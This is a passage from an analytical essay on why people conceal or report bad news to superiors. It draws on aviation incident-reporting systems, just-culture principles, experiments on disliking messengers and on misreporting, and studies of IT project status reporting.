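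Several other things changed at the same time. Controllers could now file electronically from any computer. In a briefing campaign, investigators answered controllers' worries about secrecy and punishment. Naviair also set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who acknowledged each report and told the controller what they had concluded from it. Christensen lists four influences on whether people report: fear of the consequences, what they expect to gain, whether they know the system and whether it is easy to use. The Danish changes improved all four, and the law also required controllers to report. The case is good evidence that the package worked, but nobody can say what immunity alone would have achieved.

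At least the effect lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and still averaged about 3,700 a year by March 2007. The reports also showed that runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't, mainly involved leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout, so the regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions in private flying rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to 9 in 2006. Christensen takes the decline as an improvement, and it probably was one, though the 2003 peak may mean only that the campaign had taught pilots to notice and report incursions.

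A high number of reports can also leave out whole classes of problems. Hudson describes a 1990 study by Trommelen at a petrochemical company, where the near misses workers reported had different causes from the accidents that happened. Workers reported more about hardware and design than about organization and conflicting goals. Hudson attributes this to workers reporting what they thought someone might fix and accepting the rest as part of life. Project managers might do the same, reporting a late component quickly but never mentioning that two departments want different products.

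Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in all systems that became confidential. This is only partly independent support, because one of the two works they cite for it is Nørbjerg's account of Danish air traffic control, which is also the source of the controllers' figures above.

### Dutch prosecutors charge three controllers

On December 10, 1998, a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, in poor visibility. An assistant controller had unclear radio contact with the driver and no ground radar display. She gave a trainee controller her best guess about where the truck was. On his radar, he saw the 747 at the edge of the runway and concluded that it had finished crossing, although it hadn't started. The buttons for the runway's stop lights were on a newly added panel with ambiguous labels, and the trainee's coach was also busy supervising the rest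 of the tower. The trainee cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 for take-off, and its pilots braked when they saw the 747 crossing in front of them.

LVNL, the Dutch air traffic provider, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about the system rather than the individuals. Two years after the incident, a prosecutor nonetheless charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* reports that in August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each, with 20 days in jail as the alternative. In September 2002, an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

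So there was ultimately no legal penalty. Yet controllers filed only half as many incident reports during the years of proceedings. In a talk recounted in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, recalled controllers saying "I'm not going to write myself a ticket". L, the loss a reporter fears, evidently includes years of hearings and the possibility of a criminal verdict, whatever the eventual sentence.

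The 50 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because all the versions appear to go back to LVNL, which was furious about the prosecution and wanted others to see the harm it had done. Moxon, writing in Flight International, took the figure from an argument by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organization, for laws to protect controllers. He also quoted the head of LVNL, who said "We are still suffering because of it". The versions also differ on what fell. SKYbrary refers to incident reports by controllers, while Brüggen refers to serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself. Nobody seems to have published the yearly counts.

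Reports may also have fallen because there were fewer incidents. LVNL had just received 23 recommendations for making the tower safer, though it would be surprising if these had halved the number of incidents so quickly. Flight International also quotes Erik Merckx, a safety official at Eurocontrol, as saying that reporting had not fallen in the same way across Europe. This makes a Europe-wide cause less likely and is consistent with Dutch controllers reacting to the prosecution. However, FlightGlobal later reported that Merckx blamed poor reporting rates in most European states on a lack of legal protection. Reporting in some of those countries may already have been too low to fall much further.

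*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009) used 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires to examine the effect of prosecution, and found less willingness to report in some parts of Dutch aviation. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the aviation police before moving to LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organization. One 28-year-old pilot told him that she would tell the police honestly how a hypothetical collision had happened. She was appalled when he said that such a statement could lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter. She had been candid partly because she didn't know the risk. Some of the people who report freely in any organization may not know the risk either, and a single well-publicized punishment can make them aware of it overnight.

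Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the Schiphol case, sees it differently. She considers it a solid start to a fairer system, because LVNL had been trying to keep the police and the courts out of its tower altogether. She said in 2002 that ideally controllers, inspectors and the aviation police would take so much responsibility themselves that prosecutors would have nothing left to do.

LVNL now tells the prosecutors about serious incidents and publishes them on its website, and the prosecutors wait for its internal investigation. The prosecution may have forced LVNL to become more open, as Nienhuis believes. But the improvement Brüggen describes came gradually, after the two sides had begun talking, and only after years in which controllers kept incidents to themselves.

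### Limited immunity in the United States

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots, controllers and others report problems voluntarily, grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached TWA.

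NASA runs ASRS because few pilots would confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that enforces American aviation rules and can suspend their licences. According to Hudson, reporters receive limited immunity if they file within ten days and the event was neither a crime nor an accident. Under this immunity, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty.

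ASRS was the country's first reporting system of this kind, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. The number of reports would be hard to interpret anyway. A pilot who has strayed from his assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed gains much more protection from filing a report than a pilot whose mistake nobody could have seen. Like Fields with his 10,000 parked vehicles, many users may be reporting what others were about to discover. Their reports can still prevent a crash, but they don't prove that people are volunteering well-hidden errors.

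Pilots' immunity also did little to protect American controllers. In the magazine AeroSafetyWorld, the FAA's deputy head praised the agency's "very strong safety culture", but a safety official of the controllers' union said its air traffic organization "practices a blame and punishment culture". In Britain, by contrast, non-punitive reporting was central to air traffic safety, according to Paylor (2007) in the same issue.

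A few years later, recorded errors by American controllers doubled, according to HeraldNet's *Reported errors double in air traffic control*. The head of the FAA attributed part of the increase to new tracking systems at a few facilities, which caught aircraft flying too close together that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. About a quarter of the controllers were also still in training, so they may have made more mistakes. An increase in recorded errors can therefore result from better instruments, less experienced staff or more honest reporting, and hospital error counts are ambiguous in the same way.

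### "Good news" on Universal Credit

Aviation investigators can check an air traffic controller's report against a radar recording, but a project status report contains a forecast, which is harder to check. A team can keep that forecast favourable for a long time without lying outright.

Britain's Universal Credit programme set out to merge six welfare benefits into one. In September 2013, the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that the programme had a "good news" reporting culture that limited open discussion of risks and stifled challenge. Earlier that year, the government had stopped to rethink the whole programme, and the department responsible had to write off about £34 million of new IT. When the government next published its ratings of major projects, it gave Universal Credit a new label, "reset", instead of red or amber.

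Staff can learn to report only good news if managers welcome it and hurry past everything else, so the auditors' finding could be true even if nobody was punished for reporting a problem. But the auditors made their judgement when the programme was already in trouble, and there is no count of the warnings people withheld. The finding supports the idea that reporting cultures can hide trouble from those in charge, but it doesn't show how much difference a better response from superiors would have made.

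### Just culture and the problem of drawing the line

None of these systems protects everyone. The Danish law excludes gross negligence, and ASRS excludes crimes. The UK's aviation regulator promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns about only through a report, unless they involve gross negligence. The principle behind these systems is **just culture**, in which an organization protects people who make honest errors, and even rewards them for reporting, but still punishes recklessness. GAIN Working Group E takes this definition from the psychologist James Reason and argues that a complete amnesty would lack credibility with employees, who don't want to work alongside someone who flies drunk.

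The safety consultant David Marx distinguished four kinds of behaviour. An air traffic controller who misreads a radar screen makes a human error. One who forgets to look at it when any competent colleague would have looked is negligent. One who knows he should look, realizes the danger and clears the aircraft anyway is reckless. One who foresees the result and goes ahead regardless commits an intentional violation. A just culture generally protects people from punishment for error and ordinary negligence. New Zealand's regulator used recklessness as its boundary when deciding whether to pass information from a safety investigation to its enforcement staff.

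Investigators often use Reason's **substitution test** to decide doubtful cases. They ask whether another person with similar training and experience, in the same situation and with the same information, might have done the same. If so, blaming the individual achieves little, because a replacement would be just as likely to make the mistake.

Critics object that the people who apply these categories usually do so after something has gone wrong, and usually have power over the person concerned. Sidney Dekker, who supervised Houtman's thesis, has long argued that who draws the line matters more than where it is drawn. Alaska Airlines, for example, told employees that it would generally not discipline anyone after an error investigation, except for a series of errors that showed a lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one" and left the interpretation to management. An employee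 with two honest mistakes to report would have to trust management not to treat them as a lack of care.

People also judge an act more harshly once they know how it ended. Hudson describes Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias, in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how predictable it had been. An action that seemed reasonable at the time can then look reckless to a prosecutor, a victim's relative or even a colleague.

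People in the same field can disagree widely about how to penalize the same act. Dutch aviation prosecutors presented a real case to a meeting of more than 100 members and guests of the national aeronautical association. A pilot had flown straight towards a glider airfield and swerved to avoid a glider that had just launched, and he insisted that he had broken no rules. Of those who voted, 35 percent wanted a fine, 35 percent a conditional dismissal, 23 percent a flying ban and 7 percent no action. The prosecution guidelines pointed towards a flying ban, but the prosecutor offered a settlement of €1,000, which the pilot accepted. A pilot deciding whether to report a near miss can't predict from such divided opinions how he would be treated.

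In reply, Hudson proposes that representatives of the industry and the prosecution service agree in advance on a public list of unacceptable behaviour, such as sabotage, drug use and horseplay. Anything not on the list would be immune, and reporting it would be compulsory. The list should include only behaviour that people can recognize as wrong at the time, whether or not it leads to harm. Hudson expects people to accept punishment more readily when their own profession has helped to set the rule. He also proposes telling whoever applies the substitution test only what the person being judged knew before the critical moment, which would remove much of the hindsight.

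This addresses the complaint about timing better than the complaint about power. Hudson's list also includes "reckless behaviours", which someone will still have to interpret after the event. A written rule also may not persuade people if the law is harsher. New Zealand's regulator believed that many people hesitated to report because the aviation statute still made carelessness an offence, whatever the regulator promised about using its discretion. The Dutch introduced a judge, advised by an industry panel, to decide whether a prosecutor could proceed with a case.

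Hudson also doubts that the threat of prosecution makes professionals more careful. He argues that they are deterred instead by the fear of failing to meet their own standards, which they often set far higher than necessary. Economic theory offers more insight into whether leniency reduces effort in other kinds of work.

The exclusion of accidents is harder to defend. Under the Danish law and ASRS, a controller who makes an honest error is protected if the aircraft miss each other but not if they collide. The error is the same in both cases, and investigators most need to learn from the collision. Legislators may have concluded that the public would not tolerate immunity after deaths. A project manager might likewise expect her superior to protect people who report red while the damage is small, but to look for someone to blame once it is large.

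Air traffic controllers still learn to expect that they may be either protected or punished for reporting. *Introduction to Just Culture*, teaching material for a 2026 workshop by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes two paths for a report. If the event will stay within the organization or with the regulator, the process can focus on learning. If the controller expects it to go to court, the process focuses on blame and on protecting the individual. The controller has to guess which path the report will take before deciding how much to write.

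## What experiments show about reactions to bad news

Denmark's reforms came as a package, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of immunity. An experimenter can change one thing, such as whether a boss explains a decision, and hold the rest constant. But the participants are usually strangers with little to lose, and a single experiment tests only a small part of how one person's bad news affects the next person's honesty.

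### Disliking a messenger who did nothing wrong

A superior may have good reason to be annoyed with the manager of a late project, who may have caused the delay. The 11 experiments in *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) excluded that reason by examining how people judge someone who delivers bad news without being responsible for it.

The first was a preregistered laboratory study, meaning that the researchers put their plan on record before collecting data. According to Warren (2019), in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*, participants could win an extra $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. The colleague had no control over the draw, but participants who lost still rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

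To test whether losing had simply put people in a bad mood that would make them dislike anyone in the room, the researchers asked participants to imagine a hospital appointment to learn whether a skin biopsy was cancerous. One nurse gave the result and another was there to schedule a follow-up. Bad news made people like the first nurse less but didn't affect their opinion of the second. Another study separated the effect from the irritation people feel when they hear something they disagree with.

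John and colleagues think people dislike the bearers of bad news partly because they want to make sense of chance events. In their experiments, bad news activated this desire, and activating it by other means made people dislike the messenger more. People can make sense of bad luck by supposing that somebody wanted it. In one study, people could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the research assistant who told them the result had wanted them to lose.

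A superior who has just learned of a delay will also want to make sense of it, and the manager presenting the red chart is the nearest person to blame. A low likeability rating is much less serious than a dismissal, and the participants had no power over the messenger. But a superior could do real harm without deciding to punish anyone. Warren notes that people in one of the studies also judged the bearer of bad news to be less competent, and a project manager's appraisal depends heavily on how competent she seems.

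Her warning may also carry less weight. MIT Sloan Management Review describes an experiment in which 60 students evaluated a negative report along with information about the person who had delivered it. How credible they found that person could greatly influence whether they considered the report relevant, which affected whether they would ignore it. A follow-up study found that people were more likely to ignore bad news from someone who, unlike an auditor, had no official role in reporting it. Together, these results suggest that a superior could discount a warning partly because it was unwelcome, though the researchers tested the two steps separately.

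### What weakened the dislike

People disliked messengers more when the news was unexpected or hard to understand. In one scenario, a member of airport staff announced a three-hour delay. Half of the participants learned that flights would still leave in their scheduled order, and the other half learned that another plane had taken their flight's departure slot. People whose slot had gone to another plane gave the staff member particularly low ratings, although the delay was the same for both groups.

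If the same holds for project reviews, a late red report should be especially hard to deliver. A chart that turns from green to red after five months will surprise a superior much more than one that has been yellow since the second month. Each week of concealment would then make the honest report more unpleasant to deliver, which gives someone who has already waited too long a reason to keep delaying.

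In the last two experiments, John and colleagues varied what participants knew about the messenger's motives separately from whether the news was good or bad. Participants disliked the bearer of bad news less when they knew that the bearer meant well. A project manager could therefore open with what she wants for the project and what she has already tried. Her superior could also make allowances for his own first irritation, since he would probably feel some of it even towards someone who had merely read a number off a slip of paper.

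The experiments show that people can dislike a messenger who is not at fault. Most people who report red, however, are partly to blame for the problem. The experiments don't measure how much more a superior dislikes a messenger who shares the blame, or whether good intentions help that messenger as much as they help a blameless one.

### A workplace that promises rewards

In *Reporting bad news about software projects*, Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003) ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore to measure how inclined participants were to report bad news about a software project. A later summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, apparently of the same study, gives the samples as 162 working professionals in the United States and 192 in Singapore, all taking master's-level evening classes.

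The researchers looked at the influence of organizational climate, which they defined as whether reporting bad news was likely to bring reward or punishment, and of how easily someone could keep the news hidden over time. These correspond to p, the chance of punishment, and s, the chance of exposure, in the earlier inequality. Americans responded more strongly to the climate, and Singaporeans to whether they could hide the news.

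The favourable climate thus promised a reward, not just safety from punishment. According to the summary, the Americans responded more strongly to "promises of rewards for accurate reporting". Comparing reward with punishment leaves out neutral acceptance, so if people are more willing to report when they expect a reward, the difference could come from removing the threat, adding the reward or both.

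The scenario also told participants what kind of organization they were in, whereas Ford's executives had to infer it from what happened to Mark Fields over several weeks. The experiment tests whether an existing belief about how bad news will be received affects what people say they would do. It doesn't measure how many calm responses a new chief executive would need to give to change that belief.

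*Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) addresses part of that gap. In this role-playing experiment, managerial practices, organizational structures and policies, and demographic differences between employees and top managers all contributed to a climate of silence. All three affected people's willingness to report, both directly and through that climate. But "managerial practices" is a broad category, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of one reaction in one meeting.

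Both experiments also measured what people said they would do in a hypothetical scenario, with no real bonus at stake when they chose whether to speak up.

### Lying to a boss who rejected an idea

Behrend, Weißenberger and Bauch (2026), in *A boo is louder than a cheer*, gave people money to lie for, and they looked at how a boss's earlier decision affected a later report. They recruited 192 students at a European university and divided them into 64 groups, each with a manager and two employees of an imaginary restaurant business. The experiment then went as follows:

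1. Each employee spent ten minutes writing an idea for a new restaurant.
2. The manager rated both ideas for creativity, accepted the better one and rejected the other. Everyone knew in advance that one idea had to lose.
3. In half the groups, the employees received only a polite note with the decision. In the other half, the note also explained that the manager had taken a lot of time over the proposals, could afford only one and had chosen the more creative.
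4. The employees played a memory game in which they served virtual guests and earned tips. An employee who made no mistakes earned 2,475 lira, the currency of the experiment.
5. Each employee privately learned the total and reported a figure to the manager, who received a third of whatever the employee reported.

The manager never learned how much the employee had really earned. The researchers measured misreporting as the share of tips an employee hid, so someone who earned 2,475 lira and reported 1,000 had hidden about 60 percent.

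They then ran a second experiment with 298 people recruited online, who averaged 22 years of work experience. Participants read about Robin, an employee whose manager, Charlie, had accepted or rejected Robin's idea for redesigning the restaurant where they worked, and predicted how much of the day's tips Robin would report.

| Share of tips hidden | Idea accepted | Idea rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no explanation | 44% | 55% |
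| Laboratory, with explanation | 46% | 42% |
| Predictions about Robin, no explanation | 20% | 41% |
| Predictions about Robin, with explanation | 15% | 23% |

In the laboratory, a rejection without an explanation was associated with 11 percentage points more hiding, and the gap disappeared when an explanation was given. The sums were tiny. At 750 lira to the euro, an employee with full tips who hid everything gained €1.10, so hiding an extra 11 percent was worth about 12 cents.

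The laboratory evidence is also statistically weak. The 11-point gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations. In the researchers' main analysis, if rejection had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 5 percent of the time. That analysis adjusts for how much participants wanted to look good, measured as the difference between what they reported and what they thought another person would have reported. Without the adjustment, that probability rises to 11 percent.

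The adjustment is open to question because it uses the reported tip, which also determines how much an employee hid. An unadjusted comparison would need roughly 190 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this small by the usual two-sided standard, and Behrend and colleagues had 32.

Comparing accepted and rejected employees is also difficult because the managers chose whom to reject. The rejected employees had written ideas that their managers found weaker, and they may have differed in other ways too. The researchers decided at random who received an explanation, so it is fairer to compare rejected employees who got one with those who didn't. The share hidden was 42 percent with an explanation and 55 percent without. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time, again on a one-sided test with the same adjustment.

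In the second experiment the researchers also assigned acceptance and rejection at random, and the results were much clearer. Without an explanation, participants expected a rejected Robin to hide about twice as much as an accepted one, a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. That is more than double the effect in the laboratory, where people decided about their own money. The scenario stressed that Robin had worked hard on the idea and was convinced it was very creative, which may have increased the effect. People may also expect others to take revenge more readily than they actually do. This difference from the laboratory result is a reason to be careful with the software project scenarios, which could be right about the direction of a climate's effect on behaviour but exaggerate its size.

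### Resentment instead of fear

In the tip experiment, nobody could punish an employee for an honest report or catch a dishonest one, so p and s in the inequality were both zero. If the rejection made people hide more, it can't have been because they were afraid of the manager.

Behrend and colleagues attribute the effect to reciprocity, the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. They asked employees whether the manager's decision was fair and whether the manager had meant it to be, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Accepted employees averaged 5.83 without an explanation and 5.56 with one. Rejected employees averaged 3.72 without an explanation and 4.95 with one. Employees who saw the manager as less kind also hid more. This correlation is consistent with reciprocity but doesn't prove that it caused the effect.

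If they are right, the inequality leaves out an important motive. A manager who no longer fears punishment might still slant her status report because she resents how her superior treated her over something else. In the experiment, the rejection concerned a restaurant idea, and the lie that followed was about tips. A superior could respond perfectly to every red status report and still get worse information after curtly turning down a budget request.

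Like the news in the messenger experiments, a rejection is unwelcome, but here the boss delivers it and the subordinate dislikes him for it. In both sets of experiments, people reacted less harshly when they had reason to think the other person meant well. In the laboratory, employees learned almost nothing new from the explanation except that the manager had made an effort, since the instructions had already mentioned the limited budget and the importance of creativity. They apparently took the explanation more as a sign of good intentions than as information.

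This matters when a superior can't give a troubled project what it needs. A manager who shows a red chart may ask for four more engineers when there are none to spare, and a plain "no" could easily feel like a penalty for honesty. If the superior explains why he can't help and that he looked for a way, the conversation takes a few more minutes but may prevent some of the resentment.

He would have to mean it, though. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made sure they sounded considerate. They acknowledge that an explanation might not help, and could even backfire, if it seems insincere or makes the decision look unfair.

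### Speaking up again, and watching someone else do it

Hidden tips are a rather indirect measure of candour. Danielle King, Ann Marie Ryan and Linn Van Dyne (2019) studied something closer to it, how the explanation given for a refusal affects whether people speak up again. But a superior can only refuse a proposal or request. A red chart may contain neither, in which case the superior can only react well or badly to the news itself.

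An executive can also ignore a warning, but then he shouldn't count on receiving it again through another channel. *Will They Report It?* (Sajeev and Crnkovic, 2012) examined how graduate software engineers would report bad news, including whether they would take it further up the hierarchy if their supervisor ignored them. Participants with work experience didn't differ significantly from those without it. The study concludes that engineering courses should teach people their ethical responsibility to communicate bad news effectively, so Sajeev and Crnkovic evidently didn't think they could rely on engineers to persist.

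Onlookers have to decide whether what they saw applies to them. Some indirect evidence comes from *The effect of admitting fault versus shifting blame on expectations for others*. About 180 people read about a failed website launch after which the chief executive either accepted responsibility, blamed others or said that nobody was to blame. Accepting responsibility surprised them much more (an average rating of 5.25) than blaming others (2.99) or saying that nobody was to blame (2.67). But it didn't significantly change how much blame-shifting they expected in general.

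That is roughly what one would expect if people hold a firm belief about how leaders behave and treat a single good example as an exception. The comparison with a project review is loose, because the participants read about a leader who admitted his own failure, whereas Ford's executives watched how a leader treated someone else's. The executives also had much more reason than the participants to revise their opinion of that particular leader, since he was their boss.

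### No direct test of the first red report

None of these experiments varied how a superior responded to a first red report and then measured what the reporter, or anyone watching, reported next. Each tested a related step that differs enough from this one that a good first response could have a larger or smaller effect than any of the numbers above.

The emotional starting point differs. Someone who submits a restaurant idea hopes for praise and is disappointed by a rejection, whereas someone who admits that her project is failing expects trouble and is relieved by calm acceptance. An experiment on disappointed people can't show how grateful relieved people would be, or whether their gratitude would make them more honest next time. The stakes differ even more, because a student who lies for €1.10 in front of a stranger, after a single decision, has far less to lose than a manager who has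 a mortgage and will work for the same boss next year.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could have small teams run simulated projects over several rounds, with software producing setbacks at random. In an early round, an actor posing as a team member would report red. The superior would then follow one of four scripts: punish him, ignore him, accept the report neutrally, or thank him and send help. Because the software would record the true state of every project, the researchers could count how many later setbacks the other members concealed.

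The same design could help with the disagreement about what happened at Ford. Half the teams would see only the superior's friendly words before their next report. The other half would first see the actor return for another round, still in his position and with the promised help delivered. If both halves became equally honest, the words would have been enough. If only the second half did, that would support the account that Ford's executives waited for weeks to see what became of Fields.

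## What surveys and interviews show about superiors and honest reporting

Surveys and interviews cover managers with real projects, real bosses and careers to protect, which experiments can only imitate. But bosses aren't assigned to projects at random, so if managers who trust their superior also report more honestly, the trust may have led to the honesty, or a healthy project may have led to both.

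### How often managers slant their reports

The estimate that experienced software project managers write biased reports 60 percent of the time comes from a simulation model, according to *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014). The model drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, and the estimate applies only to high-risk projects. MIT Sloan Management Review presents it as the result of a review of 56 managers' records, which makes it sound more solid than it is. By the paper's figures, optimistic bias is twice as likely as pessimistic bias, so out of 100 reports on high-risk projects, about 40 would be rosier than the manager's own view, 20 would be gloomier, and 40 would match it.

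An honest report can still be wrong, because the manager may have misjudged the project. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the most accurate reports come from pessimists, whose negative slant tends to offset their mistakes in assessing a project.

### Power, trust and the superior's own candour

In 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith published a survey of 561 project managers about how they had reported on a recent project. It remains one of the larger studies of how managers report to executives in practice. The researchers distinguished optimistic biasing, which makes a project look better than it is, from pessimistic biasing, which makes it look worse. They examined how both kinds of selective reporting varied with five features of the relationship between the manager and the executive in charge.

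Three of these features were directly related to selective reporting: the executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and the quality of the executive's communication. The other two, how well the executive understood systems development and whether the executive and manager belonged to the same organization, were indirectly related.

Power here meant the executive's ability to affect the manager's future career, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, and managers were more likely to slant their reports optimistically when the executive had a lot of it. In the inequality from the opening section, power raises L, the loss a manager suffers if her superior punishes her. Trust roughly corresponds to a low value of p, where p is the chance that he punishes her.

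Executives can't easily give up power, and often shouldn't, since they also use it to find money and staff for troubled projects. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests pairing powerful executives with powerful project managers, or having managers also report to a project office whose head mentors them. The danger seems greatest when the executive has personally championed the project. One interviewee thought that telling an executive vice president to stop such a project would probably be "career suicide".

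Communication is easier to change. Employees were more truthful when they thought their superiors gave them good information and were candid with them. An executive who hides a coming budget cut from his project managers may therefore lead them to report less truthfully to him.

Korzaan and Brooks (2015), in *The Silent Treatment in IT Projects*, found that the negative consequences people expected from reporting a project's status predicted how inclined they were to report it. The link held for both sexes but was stronger for men. When Keil and others asked members of the Project Management Institute about a hypothetical failing project, trust in the supervisor mattered more than any other factor in the study.

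Honest reporting also depends on the reporter's character and workplace. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, risk takers, people with high career ambitions, and those in workplaces where people mainly looked after themselves were more likely to misreport. People whose workplaces followed rules strictly misreported less. A superior who reacts well to bad news may therefore get quite different results from two teams.

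All these surveys depend on people admitting to a researcher that they misled their boss or would do so. Some of the people who are best at concealment presumably didn't admit it.

### A cycle of distrust between project teams and auditors

Interviews can show how a reporting relationship deteriorates, which a single questionnaire can't. Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying nine IT projects in six agencies of one American state, conducting 118 interviews with 95 people. The state's legislature had created an oversight board to certify major IT projects, and the state controller could not release money to a project until the board certified it. When the researchers chose the nine projects, the board rated eight green and one yellow. The researchers found some misreporting in all but one of the nine projects.

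The largest project was a statewide system for police, fire and rescue services, estimated to cost more than $100 million. The distrust there began before the project. An earlier head of IT at the agency had expected the board to reject a different system, so she developed it without asking for certification. The board found out just before the launch and publicly interrogated her successor, who had not been in office when it happened. Managers on the new project believed the board had treated their agency worse than others ever since.

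Keil and colleagues describe a cycle that then feeds itself:

1. Auditors question a project's reports, sometimes in a public meeting.
2. The project's managers conclude that the questions are unfair or of no use to the project.
3. They put as little effort as possible into their reports and volunteer nothing that someone might use against them.
4. The auditors notice the gaps and put them down to incompetence or deception.
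5. They ask more questions, and the managers feel even more unfairly treated.

One small incident on the police and fire project illustrates most of these steps. Auditors asked a manager whether he had a schedule showing which counties would get the system next. He knew the order but not yet the dates, so he said no. Soon the state's chief technology officer called the agency, and the agency's head complained that the team didn't even have a schedule. A senior manager admitted, "We did not want to answer their questions because of who they are."

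Much of the misreporting involved no false statement, so someone checking only whether the status colours were truthful could miss much of it. A supervisor on another project knew that his team couldn't finish its training by the deadline. The monthly report contained the figures that proved this, but he didn't list the training as a risk, and the auditors didn't do the calculation. Managers elsewhere released each version of their software on the promised date after quietly removing some of its functions. On a third project, the reports used a budgeted rate of $60 an hour for contractors, whatever the contractors actually cost. Agencies also split projects into pieces small enough to avoid the board altogether.

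The auditors did not fully trust the reports from any project. Over two months, two of them rated their confidence in the reports from all 33 active projects. Their ratings ran from 40 to 90 percent, most often 70. They spent more effort checking the projects they trusted less. They also kept a list of more than 100 checks secret from the agencies, because they feared that managers would write their reports to pass them. By then each side had good reason to distrust the other, so neither had much reason to be open first.

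Keil and colleagues are inconsistent about how widespread the cycle was. They say they saw all of it in five projects and parts of it in the other four, but also that the one project without misreporting showed none of it. That project's team had agreed with the auditors on what the reports should contain. The auditors had still angered its managers by insisting on attending their monthly meetings, so close scrutiny doesn't always lead to concealment.

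Anandasivam and Premm's survey of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies gives another reason not to blame scrutiny itself. People were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and lacking in controls. The two findings are compatible if controls make concealment harder while hostile questioning discourages honesty. At Ford, Mulally made everyone's data visible and forbade humiliating questions, which would have given him the benefit of controls without causing the same resentment.

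### Whether one generous response can break the cycle

The same researchers warn in MIT Sloan Management Review that once such a cycle is firmly established, attempts to create friendly encounters and more openness no longer work, and an organization can reach "a point of no return". Replacing the people involved may not help if the same pressures act on their successors.

If they are right, the tally in the opening section is too optimistic. It assumes that managers recognize every lenient response as lenient, but a distrustful manager may not. One member of the oversight board said he had moved much of his questioning into private conversations to spare people embarrassment, but some managers still found his public remarks condescending. Ford's executives likewise took Mulally's applause to mean that Fields was finished.

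The manager with the familiar boss needed to see six honest reports go unpunished before she would speak. If she dismisses every second one as an act, she needs to see twelve. If she dismisses them all, her superior can no longer persuade her to speak, however many she sees.

The superior has to recover as well. An executive who has received slanted reports for years may respond to the first honest one by wondering what else is wrong, asking for more documents and sending someone to check. He may regard this as ordinary care, but to the manager it looks like a penalty for admitting trouble, and her colleagues will probably agree.

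The warning rests on fairly little evidence, though. Keil and colleagues relied on people's memories for most of what happened before they arrived, and they did not observe a series of attempted repairs failing. They are more hopeful in their longer paper, where they suggest that each side reveal its techniques to the other, including the auditors' secret checks. They expect this to reverse the cycle but say it would need testing.

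In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, people who had broken someone's trust regained it through a consistent series of trustworthy actions, but trust never fully recovered when they had also deceived that person. This supports the idea that repairing trust takes repeated good conduct. It also suggests that a superior's trust may be harder to regain than the staff's, because the staff deceived the superior.

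Mulally came from another company, so Ford's executives had no old grievances against him. Newcomers don't always have that advantage. The agency's new head of IT suffered for something her predecessor had done, and the grievance carried over to a different project.

It is uncertain how far this applies to an ordinary boss. Keil and colleagues hesitate to extend their theory to purely hierarchical reporting, such as a programmer reporting to a project manager. Many managers they interviewed complained that the board criticized them without helping. A superior who controls budgets and staff can offer help that an outside auditor can't, so a superior's generous response could do more to restore trust.

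### Openness in restaurants and a healthcare organization

Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* summarizes two studies by James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) of bosses at a casual restaurant chain. In the first, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts answered questions about their general manager's behaviour, how safe they felt speaking up and how much they did so. In the second, Detert and Burris followed 223 shift managers over ten months.

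Detert and Burris compared a manager's openness to input with transformational leadership, a more inspirational style of leading people towards change. In the first study, both were associated with more voice, meaning employees speaking up. In the second, only openness was associated with voice once the researchers took into account how much people had spoken up earlier. Psychological safety statistically accounted for part of the relationship between openness and voice in the first study and all of it in the second. Detert and Burris also distinguish managers who merely announce an open-door policy from those whose behaviour clearly welcomes voice.

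The effects were modest. Leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in voice among employees in the first study and 2 percent in the second. The second figure would have been 8 percent without an adjustment for earlier voice. This adjustment is useful because outspoken people tend to stay outspoken whoever their boss is. But it also removes any influence the boss had before the first questionnaire, so 2 percent may be too low.

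Detert and Burris have another reason to suspect that their figures are near the lower bound. A cook who falls out with his manager can find similar work at another restaurant nearby. He has less to lose than a specialist whose skills are valuable mainly to her current employer, so he has less fear for an open manager to remove.

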